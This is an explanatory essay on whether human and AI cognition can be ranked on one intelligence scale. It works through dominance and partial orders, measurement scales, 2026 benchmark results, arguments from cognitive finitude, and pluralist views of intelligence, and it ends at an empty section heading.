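# Can human and AI cognition be ranked on one scale of intelligence?

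## What it would take to rank minds on one scale

Comparisons between artificial and human intelligence usually assume that intelligence is a quantity. Someone who expects AI to become "more intelligent than humans" pictures a line with mice near the bottom, chimpanzees and people further up, and machines eventually moving past them. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether such a line exists. If it does, "human cognition is inferior to AI" is a claim about positions on the line, and could in principle be settled by measurement. Otherwise, the claim needs some other meaning before anyone can test it.

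The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject what they call the linear model of intelligence, which places all intelligent beings, at least roughly, on one line from less to more intelligent. On this model, a chess program, which they count as "narrow AI", sits below the human level because it does only one thing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) sits at about the human level, and superintelligence sits well above it. "Linear" describes the ranking, not the speed of progress, so a person can expect AI to improve exponentially and still hold the linear model.

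The best-known uses of the idea concern the upper end of the scale. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine", one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. The philosopher Bostrom (2014) took up the argument in *Superintelligence*. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel). He compared progress to a train that will probably run straight through "Humanville Station", the point of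 human-level intelligence. *My Childhood Role Model* (Read the Sequences), an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, includes a drawing of the scale as a line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein near the left end and a long stretch to their right.

### Orders and dominance

A single scale puts minds in a total order, which means that for any two minds, either one ranks higher or they are level. If A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A must also rank above C. A partial order follows this second rule but leaves some pairs unranked.

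Suppose three agents take two tests, each marked out of ten. P scores 8 and 6, Q scores 5 and 9, and R scores 4 and 5. One agent dominates another if it does at least as well on every task considered and better on at least one. P and Q therefore both dominate R, but neither dominates the other, because P scores higher on the first test and Q on the second. Dominance gives only a partial order here, since it places R below P and Q but does not rank P and Q relative to each other.

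A weighted average would rank all three, but the order of P and Q would depend on the weights chosen. Let *w* be the weight on the first test and 1 − *w* the weight on the second. P's overall score is then 8*w* + 6(1 − *w*), or 6 + 2*w*. Q's is 9 − 4*w* and R's is 5 − *w*. P beats Q when *w* is more than one half, loses when it is less, and ties with Q on 7 when it is exactly one half. R comes last whatever the weight.

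P and Q are not equal, even though neither ranks above the other. If they were equal, raising P's first score from 8 to 9 would put P ahead. By dominance it does not, because Q still leads on the second test. Two agents are incomparable when neither is more intelligent than the other and they are not equal either. A defender of the linear model can reply that dominance is too cautious a rule and that one particular weighting is correct. The defender would then need a reason for that weighting, and a common unit for the two abilities would supply one. Abilities are incommensurable when there is no common unit for measuring how much of one is worth how much of the other. Even then, some agents can be compared; for example, P is ahead of R whatever a mark on one test is worth in marks on the other.

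Real results can fall into the same pattern. In a trial that The Korea Times' *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (2026) describes, a reporter gave three AI tools 28 English reading questions and 46 mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam of November 2026. A paid version of Claude Opus 5.5 answered all of them correctly. The free version of Perplexity got 27 and 44 right, and free ChatGPT got 28 and 32, leaving twelve mathematics answers unconfirmed. Claude dominates both of the others. Between ChatGPT and Perplexity there is no dominance, because ChatGPT was one question ahead in English and Perplexity twelve ahead in mathematics. Few people would hesitate over that pair, though. If one averages the percentages, ChatGPT comes out on top only when English counts for about 88% of the total. So a partial order can become much more complete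 once people agree on a range of reasonable weights, even if they never agree on one exact set. (The reporter did not hold timings, settings or tool use constant, so the scores serve better as an illustration than as a ranking of products.)

The concept of dominance makes the definitions from Good and Bostrom seem less dependent on a single scale than their reputation suggests. Good's machine surpasses every person at all intellectual activities, which is dominance by a wide margin. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows a few exceptions. Someone who rejects a single scale of intelligence can accept both definitions and worry about such a machine as much as anyone else.

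Under the dominance rule, a machine can overtake a person without ever stopping at Humanville Station, the point where it has "human-level" intelligence. Suppose a machine starts with R's scores of 4 and 5, improves to Q's 5 and 9, and ends with 9 and 10. A person with P's scores, 8 and 6, dominates the machine at first, then neither dominates the other, and finally the machine dominates the person. The two are never level. A single overall score would create a point where they are level, but its position would depend on how the two scores were weighted.

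Placing a narrow system at the lower end of the scale also depends on how tasks are weighted. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, so on any list of tasks that includes chess, no human matched or beat it at every task. Almost everybody would still rank Deep Blue below people, but doing so means choosing to give breadth a lot of weight.

### What the numbers on a scale mean

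Even if people agreed on how to order minds, they would still have to decide what the numbers mean. On an ordinal scale, the numbers give only rank, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in what is measured, but the zero is arbitrary, so 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10. A ratio scale, such as those for length and weight, has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense.

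*Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) gives an openly made-up scale with rats at 10, chimpanzees at 30, the village idiot at 60, average humans at 100 and Einstein at 200. The order is unremarkable, but if the distances also count, the village idiot is much closer to a chimpanzee (30 points) than to Einstein (140 points). Yudkowsky's drawing puts much the same creatures in the same order, but with a vastly larger gap between the chimpanzee and the village idiot than between the village idiot and Einstein. He recalls that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter looked at the diagram in 2006 and objected that Einstein "should be way off on the right". The two men agreed on the order but disagreed about the spacing, which the order doesn't determine. Yudkowsky was thinking of differences between brain designs, which are small between any two humans. A scale of scientific achievement could space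 the same people quite differently.

Ratio claims, such as "ten times more intelligent", also require a quantity that can be multiplied. *Superintelligence 5*, a discussion of the forms that superintelligence could take, compares ways of speeding up a search for a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit faster than one. Speed and headcount can be multiplied, but for the quality of thinking, *Superintelligence 5* finds it "not obvious how to multiply qualitative intelligence by a particular factor".

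Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a curve showing intelligence growing exponentially over time also presupposes an ordering of intelligences on its vertical axis. The curve needs units as well. If the numbers are only ordinal, we can relabel the levels in any way that preserves their order, and some relabelling will turn any steadily rising curve into a straight line. A claim about how fast intelligence grows along Good's chain of machines, each designing a better one, therefore needs units, even though the chain itself needs only an order.

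Relabelling marks can also change how totals compare. Squaring every mark in the example of P, Q and R changes nobody's position on either test. P and Q each had 14 marks in total before squaring, but afterwards P has 100 and Q has 106. If the marks are merely ordinal, there is no reason to prefer the original numbers to their squares, so there is no fact about which total is right. P and Q still dominate R, because dominance depends only on who did better on each test. A ranking by dominance therefore needs only ordinal marks, while an overall score needs marks with meaningful units.

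### Results from late 2026

By late 2026, AI systems had outscored nearly everyone on some very hard tests but still failed at everyday errands. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that an AI system scored 535.4 out of 600 at that year's International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. By its builders' own figures, the best human scored 498.27 and a gold medal required 361.12. Claude's perfect exam paper followed in November. Two new benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI systems) released on 24 November showed failures on easier tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising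 from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8%, with a best score of 92.4%, when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. The team chose its seed prompts partly because at least one model had already failed them, so the results do not estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The other benchmark, ShellBench, has 100 everyday jobs such as reconciling expenses and booking venues. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leading model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, completed 62.5%. In 79.5% of cases, agents overlooked that a child needed picking up from school, one of the more common lapses according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*.

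### Four readings of "inferior"

Someone who calls human cognition inferior to AI may mean that people do worse on a given task, do worse on every task that matters, have a lower overall score, or have less worth or authority. These claims require different evidence.

The claim about a given task is the easiest to check. A contest under equal conditions can test it, as long as the claim specifies the people, the AI and the date. The date matters because the answer can change quickly. About five years before Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, OpenAI gave a set of basic mathematics problems to children aged nine to twelve and to an AI system, and the children won by 60% to 55%. What counts as the AI also matters. On the 2025 olympiad problems, one model Ginsburg describes scored 291 after its training. It scored 468, above the gold-medal line of 438.3, when its builders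 added a procedure that generated, evaluated and refined many solutions. UA.News reports that in ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in one harness (the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions) and lost to it in another. Such tests always measure a model together with its harness. Equal conditions are also hard to define, since a person and a machine may do very different amounts of computation within the same time limit.

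To say that people are inferior to a machine on every task that matters is to claim dominance, which is a much stronger claim. Wins on separate tests support it only gradually, because a critic can always propose another task, while one important task on which people reliably do better would refute it. Counting mugs and remembering the school run are natural candidates, but a machine's score of 92.4% or 62.5% cannot show that people do better without people's results on the same tasks. Both sides also need to agree in advance which tasks matter. Otherwise one side can keep finding exceptions and the other can keep calling them trivial. They also need to agree on which people the machine is compared with. If P and Q are both human, a machine that scores 9 and 7 dominates P but not Q, and to dominate both it would need at least 8 and 9. Good's phrase "any man however clever" implies the harder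 comparison, in which the machine has to outdo the best person at each activity.

An overall score could place people below AI even while people kept the lead on some tasks. Such a score requires a list of tasks, a way to put their marks into common units, and weights, along with evidence that the ranking does not depend on arbitrary choices among these. Strong correlations between task scores would help, because most weightings would then produce nearly the same ranking. Evidence that a test measures the same thing in people as in machines would help too. Even with both, the total would not be informative for every purpose. Late in November 2026 the AI blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, described OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as having "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom", because it could solve extremely hard problems but had extreme difficulty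 working out what the user wanted. A buyer would want to know both facts, which an average of the two would not show.

No test score bears directly on a mind's moral worth. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider whether intelligence confers moral standing in its own right or matters only because it correlates with other things, such as sentience or membership in a moral community. In AI, those correlations might be absent. On either view, going from "scores higher" to "counts for more" requires a moral premise that somebody has to defend. In *Strange Intelligence*, a draft on the moral puzzles of unhumanlike AI, Schwitzgebel discusses possible AI persons who deserve rights fully equal to those of humans while living in radically different ways. If such persons are possible, minds don't have to be similar to have equal moral standing.

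Authority, meaning a claim to other people's deference, is partly an empirical question. A record of being right on the subject supports the claim, and so does other people's ability to check. In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each said that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that computers can solve some problems only by trying nearly every possible answer. Three computer scientists who had built careers around the hypothesis were helping to organise an independent review when they spoke to the news agency AFP for The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*. Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis with Russell Impagliazzo, said that a company's announcement was no substitute for the community's assessment. Impagliazzo would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind the result. Both men could concede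 that a machine had outdone them on a problem central to their careers and still decline to accept its answer without independent review.

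## Arguments from the limits of finite minds

One philosophical argument, if it worked, would make it unnecessary to test machines against people task by task, because it concludes that no single ranking of minds exists. It starts from finitude, the condition of having limited time, memory, data, senses and means of communication, and it has three premises:

1. Every cognitive agent is finite.
2. An agent's perspective, the way it represents problems and selects what matters, suits its own particular limits.
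3. Perspectives that suit different limits succeed on different problems.

This supposedly means that no single ranking orders all agents. Philosophers, biologists and cognitive scientists supplied the parts of this argument, mostly for other purposes, and few of them drew this conclusion.

Premise 1 is true of machines as well as people. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a paper on runaway machine improvement, notes that software needs hardware for memory, communication and processing, and that physics limits what any hardware can do. The cost of chips, electricity and training data constrains an AI system long before it reaches those physical limits. Comparing people with AI therefore means comparing two finite things with different limits.

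### Kant's knowers and Uexküll's animals

Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) contains the best-known account of a finite intellect. According to Kant, human beings cannot produce objects by thinking of them. Objects have to affect our senses, and the understanding then organises what we receive under concepts. Kant calls our capacity to be affected in this way "sensibility". He contrasts it with "intellectual intuition", the power of a mind such as God's to know things without having to receive anything. Human sensibility arranges everything it receives in space and time, and the understanding contributes the categories, twelve basic concepts that include cause and substance.

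Gomes, Moore and Stephenson argue in *On the Necessity of the Categories* that Kant leaves open whether other finite minds could receive the world in forms other than space and time, although readers often credit him with the idea that they might. Kant writes that all finite beings may necessarily agree with humans on this point, "though we cannot decide this". The idea of a sensibility without space and time contains no contradiction, but for Kant that does not show that one is really possible. So he leaves room for premise 2 but offers no evidence that minds with other forms of sensibility exist. Gomes and colleagues also find that neither Kant's text nor his system settles whether he believed other finite minds could think with different categories. That question matters for comparing minds, because two knowers who sensed the world differently but both thought in terms of cause and substance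 would share a good deal of common ground.

Kant's notion of finitude does little for premise 3, which is about success at problems. It has no degrees. A computer with a million times a person's memory would still have to get its data from somewhere, so in Kant's sense it would be exactly as finite as a person. (Some philosophers deny that people are finite in this sense. The Chinese philosopher Mou Zongsan argued that humans can have intellectual intuition, and Hui (2021), in *On the Limit of Artificial Intelligence*, uses Mou's interpretation of Kant to ask how there could be different concepts of intelligence.)

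The biologist Jakob von Uexküll gave premise 2 an empirical form. In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934) he described the *Umwelt*, the part of its surroundings that an animal can sense and act on. His most famous example is the tick. A tick waits on a twig until it detects butyric acid from a mammal's skin, then drops. It crawls when it touches hair and bores into the skin when it senses warmth. Nothing else in the wood is part of its *Umwelt*.

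Uexküll held that all animals fit their worlds equally well, but he could still compare them by the richness of those worlds, because he thought simple animals have simple worlds and complex animals have richly structured ones. The comparison is also lopsided, since a biologist can list the three signals a tick responds to but nothing in the tick's world corresponds to biology.

### How limits shape human thinking

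In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, the psychologist Griffiths (2020) argues for premise 2 as it applies to people by tracing familiar features of human thought to limits on time, computation and communication.

People have limited time to learn, so they must learn from limited data. A lifetime provides well under a million hours of experience, and early humans would not have survived if they had needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger. People therefore depend on strong inductive biases, which are factors other than the data that influence what a learner concludes. Machines can often be given more data if somebody pays for it. Griffiths calculates that the text used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, amounts to more than 5,000 years of continuous speech.

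Limited computation leads people to break problems into parts. A human Go player, for example, works towards recognisable subgoals. Go experts have called some moves by AI systems alien, and Griffiths suggests this is because the systems choose whatever move brings a small expected advantage many steps later, whether or not it serves a subgoal. People are also limited in how they communicate. They can't copy the contents of one brain into another, so they need language, teaching and institutions such as scientific journals to pass on what they learn, whereas engineers can copy what one AI system has learned directly into another.

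*Less is More* (2025) takes a similar view of the brain, whose tight energy budget limits working memory and the speed of neurons. It treats these limits as a design principle that favours simplicity. It also links them to the neuroscientist Horace Barlow's proposal that the brain uses efficient codes to make the best use of unreliable neurons.

These explanations are plausible, but they were proposed to fit traits already observed. Nobody can raise a group of humans with thousand-year lifespans or directly connected brains to see whether they think differently. Machines without these limits are the nearest available comparison, but they differ from people in many other ways.

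Griffiths's example of the Rubik's cube also illustrates premise 3. A computer with a gigantic lookup table can solve the cube from any position in 20 moves or fewer. The fastest human solvers need about 50, but their methods fit in a short booklet. The table is better if the aim is to use few moves, and the booklet is better if memory is scarce. Griffiths concludes that AI systems have a different "flavor" of intelligence because they face different problems, but he does not claim that the flavors can't be ranked.

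### The best program for a given machine

Judging whether a way of thinking suits a mind's limits requires a standard of success that takes those limits into account. Economists and philosophers have traditionally defined a rational agent as one that always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it knows. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian object that no real agent can do this outside trivial environments, because working out the best action takes time. A chess program that searches every line to the end will choose the right move, but it may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long and lose because it runs out of time.

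They propose to assess the program that generates the actions. Let *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) be the value of what happens when machine *M* runs program *l* in environment *E*. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program is

*l*<sub>opt</sub> = argmax *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*), taken over every program *l* that *M* can run.

No other program would do better on that machine in that environment. Unlike perfect rationality, this is a standard that some program is bound to meet.

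Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the idea to human psychology. Lieder (2020) redefines human rationality as thinking with the strategies that make the best possible use of the mind's limited resources. In the version Griffiths gives, the ideal thinker chooses the computation *c* that maximises

max<sub>*a*</sub> E<sub>*c*</sub>[*u* | *a*] − cost(*c*).

The first term is the expected utility *u* of whichever action *a* looks best once *c* is done. The second is the cost of doing *c*. A rule of thumb that sometimes errs can therefore be a better choice than an exact calculation. Griffiths uses this to explain how people can seem error-prone to psychologists yet impress computer scientists by solving so many problems with such limited resources. The explanation depends on independent evidence about the limits, because a theorist who can set cost(*c*) after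 seeing what people do can make almost any behaviour look optimal.

Two agents can both be bounded-optimal, meaning that each makes the best possible use of its machine, and still get unequal results because one machine is faster. Russell and Subramanian describe an agent with three decision procedures. One takes 2 seconds and yields a decision of quality 0.2, another takes 5 seconds for 0.5, and the last takes 7 seconds for 0.7. They prove that with a known deadline, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If the deadline is 6 seconds, that is the 5-second procedure, which scores 0.5. On a machine twice as fast, the 7-second procedure takes only 3.5 seconds, so the best program scores 0.7.

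Two minds are not equally intelligent, then, just because each is well adapted to its limits. By that reasoning, a well-programmed mail sorter (one of Russell and Subramanian's examples) could be as intelligent as a human being. Their *V* is also a single number, so once someone fixes the environment and the measure of value, it puts all agents in a total order, whatever machines they run on. Lieder and Griffiths likewise picture possible minds at different levels of performance, with many different mechanisms at each level.

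Two agents can be incomparable only when the environment varies. Suppose the deadline on the slower machine is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. The 7-second procedure then has a 30% chance of finishing and an expected score of 0.21, while the 5-second procedure has a 50% chance and an expected score of 0.25. If the deadline is always at 8 seconds, the 7-second procedure scores 0.7 and the 5-second procedure scores 0.5, so neither agent does better in both environments.

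Russell and Subramanian handle variation by giving each environment a probability and averaging an agent's performance across them. Here, the 7-second agent has the higher average when the fixed deadline has a probability above one sixth. These probabilities work like weights in an overall score. If an agent has a known job, such as sorting mail, researchers can get the probabilities by observing the conditions it works in. It is much less clear what they should observe for "intelligence in general".

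### Intelligence in a context

The philosopher David Barack and the AI researcher Andrew Jaegle come closest to stating the whole finitude argument. In *Extended Intelligence* (2022), they define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks, much as fragility is a disposition to break. They argue that this disposition belongs to an "agent-in-context", meaning the agent plus relevant parts of its surroundings, such as tools, language and other people.

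One example compares three men who have Alzheimer's disease. Otto eventually finds his way to a museum in Manhattan because the street grid limits where he can go. Notto carries a notebook of directions and gets there much faster. Wotto has lost his phone while hiking and can only wander at random in the woods. All three have the same illness, but their surroundings give them very different abilities to navigate.

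Barack and Jaegle infer from the thesis that intelligence is incommensurable. Agents with limited memory and processing power adapt to local conditions, and different conditions call for different trade-offs, so any measure of intelligence is relative to an agent and a context. They apply "incommensurable" to whole agents rather than to abilities, so their claim is closer to saying that the agents are incomparable. They imagine Fred, a master maker of stone axes, and George, who pushes buttons in an automated factory in the year 3000. George makes far better tools and would easily outscore Fred on a modern aptitude test, but Fred was outstanding by the standards of his own time. Comparing them as if both had grown up in George's world would not necessarily be fairer, because Fred's success depended partly on his family's access to an apprenticeship and on his willingness to submit to authority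 for years, which might not help him there.

A critic can reject the first step, that the notebook is part of what is intelligent. Notto's intelligence might simply need the notebook, as a plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen even though carbon dioxide is not part of the plant. Barack and Jaegle call this problem "profound" and respond by excluding background conditions that matter to tasks of every type. Their test excludes oxygen, because people need it for everything, but includes the notebook, because it matters to navigation in particular. They don't claim that the test settles every case.

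Even someone who accepts the thesis can rank agents for many purposes. Barack and Jaegle say that Otto is more intelligent with a notebook than without one, relative to a measure of navigation. They also accept that one can compare agents task by task or impose an overall metric. But they deny that any single ranking of this sort captures all the relevant comparisons over all agents, contexts and tasks. A defender of a common scale would have to argue that some contexts matter more than others and say why.

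The obvious context in which to compare people and AI is the work and daily life of people now. Barack and Jaegle consider a machine that beats the smartest human at everything humans currently do. They reply that the technology behind such a machine would itself change the context, so that humans would also be different agents-in-context. Even if that is so, we could still give the human and the machine the same tasks in the new context. If the machine did better on all of them, it would dominate the human there, and many people who call human cognition inferior mean only that.

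### When one set of limits contains another

The finitude argument is weakest where it infers that minds with different limits will have different successes. On some problems, different limits don't affect the result. *The Singularity May Be Near* gives the example of checkers, for which researchers have worked out optimal play. Any two agents that play perfectly are equally good at checkers, however much they differ in other ways.

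More seriously, limits can be nested. One agent may have more time, memory and data than another, and no less of anything else. Suppose that machine *M*<sub>2</sub> can produce, within the time available, every behaviour that machine *M*<sub>1</sub> can. Under Russell and Subramanian's definition, the best program for *M*<sub>2</sub> then does at least as well in any environment as the best program for *M*<sub>1</sub>, because it is the best of a larger set. With the Rubik's cube, for example, a computer that can hold the lookup table can also hold the booklet, while a person can memorise only the booklet. Griffiths likewise depicts human problems as a subset of those that machines might face.

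A small statistics problem shows how an agent with two rules can beat agents that specialize in just one of them. Several agents estimate an unknown quantity, whose true value is 0.2, from samples that equal the true value plus random noise with a variance of 1. We score each agent by its expected squared error, so lower is better.

One agent ignores the samples and always guesses 0, for an error of 0.2², or 0.04. Another averages its *n* samples, for an expected error of 1/*n*. The fixed guess has the lower error with 10 samples (0.04 versus 0.1), the average has the lower error with 100 (0.01 versus 0.04), and the two tie at *n* = 25. Each rule suits a different limit on data, and neither dominates the other, as stated in premise 3.

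An agent that has both rules can guess 0 below 25 samples and average otherwise. It matches the better specialist at both sample sizes, so it dominates each of them. An agent that blends the rules by multiplying the average by a fraction *w* can do better still. Its expected error with *n* samples is 0.04(1 − *w*)² + *w*²/*n*, which is smallest when *w* = 0.04*n*/(0.04*n* + 1), or about 0.29 for 10 samples and 0.8 for 100.

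| Rule | Error with 10 samples | Error with 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess 0 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Average the samples | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| Switch at 25 samples | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| Blend the two rules | 0.029 | 0.008 |
| Let the samples decide | 0.095 | 0.012 |

So premise 3 can be true of two agents even if a third agent that has learned from both outperforms them. If AI systems had all the resources that people have and more, and a good way of deciding how to think about each problem, the limits of human and AI minds would not prevent a ranking.

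### Choosing, missing data and missing programs

Defenders of the finitude argument can reply that choosing between ways of thinking also uses resources. Russell and Subramanian point out that deciding what to compute is often harder than the original problem. In their example with three procedures and a 6-second deadline, suppose that the slower machine first spends 2 seconds choosing. It then has only 4 seconds left, enough for the 2-second procedure, which scores 0.2. A specialist that starts the 5-second procedure immediately would score 0.5. The faster machine needs only 1 second to choose, which leaves enough time for the procedure that scores 0.7 and takes it 3.5 seconds. The time needed to choose gives a specialist an advantage over a generalist with similar resources, but this advantage shrinks as the generalist gets faster. Designers can also do some of the choosing in advance.

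A lack of data is harder to make up for. The switching and blending agents did well because they were given the rough size of the unknown quantity. If the true value were 1, the blending agent's expected error with 10 samples would be 0.52, compared with 0.1 for plain averaging.

The agent in the last row of the table has no such advance knowledge, so it uses its samples to choose a rule. It uses the average if that lies more than one standard error (1/√*n*) from 0, and otherwise guesses 0. This threshold is natural because the average is the better rule exactly when the true value is more than one standard error from 0. Yet even with both rules available, the agent fails to match either specialist where that specialist does best. It does far worse than the fixed guess with 10 samples and slightly worse than the average with 100. More computing power alone would not fix this, because the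 missing information is not in the samples.

Much of human inductive bias is advance knowledge of this sort. Griffiths suggests that evolution gave people the equivalent of more training data. He also describes metalearning, in which engineers train a system on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from few examples. A machine could therefore acquire a bias like ours if its training tasks resembled human life closely enough.

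The result about nested machines compares the best programs that could run on each machine, but engineers still have to find those programs. A language model that has learned from billions of sentences may run on chips that could support fast, human-like learning from a few examples, even though no one has discovered how to do it. In that case, the machine could run any program the person's brain could, but today's agents may still be incomparable.

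Humans and machines also probably each have limits today that the other doesn't. Griffiths describes a person, from an engineer's point of view, as a self-contained system that carries its own power supply, finds its own energy, moves precisely and works in real time on a wide range of tasks. Engineers can usually avoid meeting all those demands at once. Meanwhile, AI systems can draw on far more text and calculation than any person. Neither side can therefore imitate everything the other does. As long as this is true, the finitude argument gives a reason to expect uneven results. But engineers can change the limits on machines. Griffiths mentions autonomous space probes, with little power and slow communications, as machines that might have to work under much the same limits as people. The argument therefore does not rule out a future machine that matches or outperforms people on every task.

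### Ranking perspectives themselves

So far the comparison has been about results. Someone could accept that a machine might reproduce everything a person does and still say that it lacks the person's perspective. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) that even complete knowledge of a bat's physiology would not let us understand its experience from the inside. Similarly, a machine that predicted all of a person's answers might have no access to how things seem to that person. That would be a serious omission in a claim to have surpassed human beings in every way, though it would not change the machine's score on any performance test.

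Yet Nagel argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that some views are more objective than others, and that a view is more objective the less it depends on the viewer's makeup and position in the world. A person who calls an object red describes how it looks to creatures with human eyes. A physicist who gives the wavelengths the object reflects describes something that creatures with different eyes could also establish, and can go on to explain why the object looks red to people.

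This gives a way to rank perspectives without adding up test scores, but it gives only a partial order, since two perspectives may each depend on peculiarities that the other avoids. A bat's perspective depends on echolocation and ours on sight, and neither contains the other. Greater objectivity is also not better in every respect, because Nagel himself holds that the objective account leaves out what experience is like. It doesn't guarantee success either, since the tick's narrow view of the world serves very well for finding blood.

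AI's place in such an order is uncertain. A system without human eyes may depend less on how things look to us, but one trained on human writing learns many human ways of categorizing the world.

Another dispute is whether some minds can grasp things that others never could. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the term "cognitive closure". A mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to understand it. McGinn argued that humans are probably closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness, even though the explanation exists. He compared humans with other animals, saying that monkeys can grasp some things that rats cannot, and humans some things that monkeys cannot.

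The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He holds that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be explained. He argues that limits of memory and speed don't create closure, because people can overcome them with writing, computers and other technology. On this view, an AI could be faster or have more memory than us, but we could come to understand whatever it understood, so the gap between us could never be like the one between us and rats.

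McGinn's position is compatible with ranking minds on a common scale, and Deutsch's is compatible with minds being incomparable. Cognitive closure makes two minds incomparable only if each can grasp something the other can't. In McGinn's example of rats, monkeys and humans, each can grasp everything the one before it can, and more, which would put them in an order. Two universal explainers have the same reach in principle, but one may be faster while the other has more memory. Without a way to weigh speed against memory, they might still have no overall order.

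Deutsch's universality also ignores how long understanding takes. Russell and Subramanian separate computability, which requires only that a program eventually return the right output, from feasibility, which requires the output at the right time. A person with enough paper could in principle carry out any calculation that a computer can, but many would take longer than a lifetime. If a theory took a machine an hour to find and a person ten thousand years to follow, humans could understand it in Deutsch's sense, but none would live long enough to do so. For finite minds, a large enough difference in speed can have the same practical effect as closure, whichever of the two philosophers is right.

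## Arguments about what "more intelligent" means

A person and a machine with different limits will probably be good at different things. Some critics of a single scale make the more basic objection that "more intelligent" may have no clear meaning for such a pair, though they differ a good deal over how much comparison this rules out.

In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) place researchers' views between two poles, intelligence realism and intelligence pluralism. Realists believe that one computational process makes any system intelligent, that scientists can discover this process, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists believe that there are many such processes, that we can understand each one only in the surroundings it developed in, and that ranking different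 systems by intelligence is impossible or meaningless.

Realists and pluralists can disagree even about an ant. Desert ants find their way home by tracking how far and in which direction they have walked. This works in open desert but would fail in a forest, where an animal has to go around obstacles and needs landmarks. A realist says that ants and people are both solving the problem of planning a path under uncertainty, and that each approximates the ideal solution to some degree. A pluralist replies that "planning a path" is an observer's description and that the ant has no such problem.

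Oldenburg and colleagues point out a problem with full pluralism. If an animal is judged only by its success in its own niche, every surviving species is intelligent, and calling one intelligent no longer distinguishes it from the others. Many researchers hold a view somewhere in between. A researcher can believe in a universal process but still test each ability separately, because nobody has a workable universal test. Someone who rejects the universal process can still think that some minds are more intelligent than others.

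### No privileged list of goals

Chilson and Schwitzgebel are closer to the pluralists. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and as more general the wider the range of goals and environments. An overall score for this capacity would again need a list of tasks and weights, and the formula could also penalize gross incompetence at something important. They argue that if one such formula, Model X, gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

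Using human abilities as the standard doesn't help, in their view, because it favours whatever our species happens to do well. People can achieve their goals in very few of the environments a mind could be in, and can't do so in the deep sea or the middle of the sky. We also can't sense electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads. Judging a self-driving car unintelligent because it fails at a chess tournament may be as unfair as a dolphin judging us stupid because we fail in the sea.

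This is a good argument against there being one correct formula, but it does not show that plausible formulas disagree about every pair of minds. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people by almost any plausible metric of narrowness. They also say that a single score loses a lot of information to the extent that abilities correlate weakly. We can find out how strongly abilities correlate by testing.

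Chilson and Schwitzgebel would rather ask how similar a mind is to ours. They call an intelligence more "familiar" the more it resembles human intelligence, and more "strange" the less it does. It can be familiar outwardly, in how it behaves, or inwardly, in the mechanisms it uses. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in a typed conversation, checks only outward familiarity, and only in language. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's, and AI is the strangest we have met, since it shares neither our evolutionary history nor our bodily needs. Familiarity also depends on who "we" are. A hunter-gatherer's intelligence may be less familiar to a city dweller than a neighbour's is, without being any lower.

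AI's difference from humans is no reason to rank either higher, since humans differ just as much from AI. A system can even become more like humans by getting worse. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, considers the common definition of AGI as AI whose behaviour on ordinary cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal person's. She says today's chatbots would have to be "dumbed down" in some respects to meet it.

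### Intelligence as a term of praise

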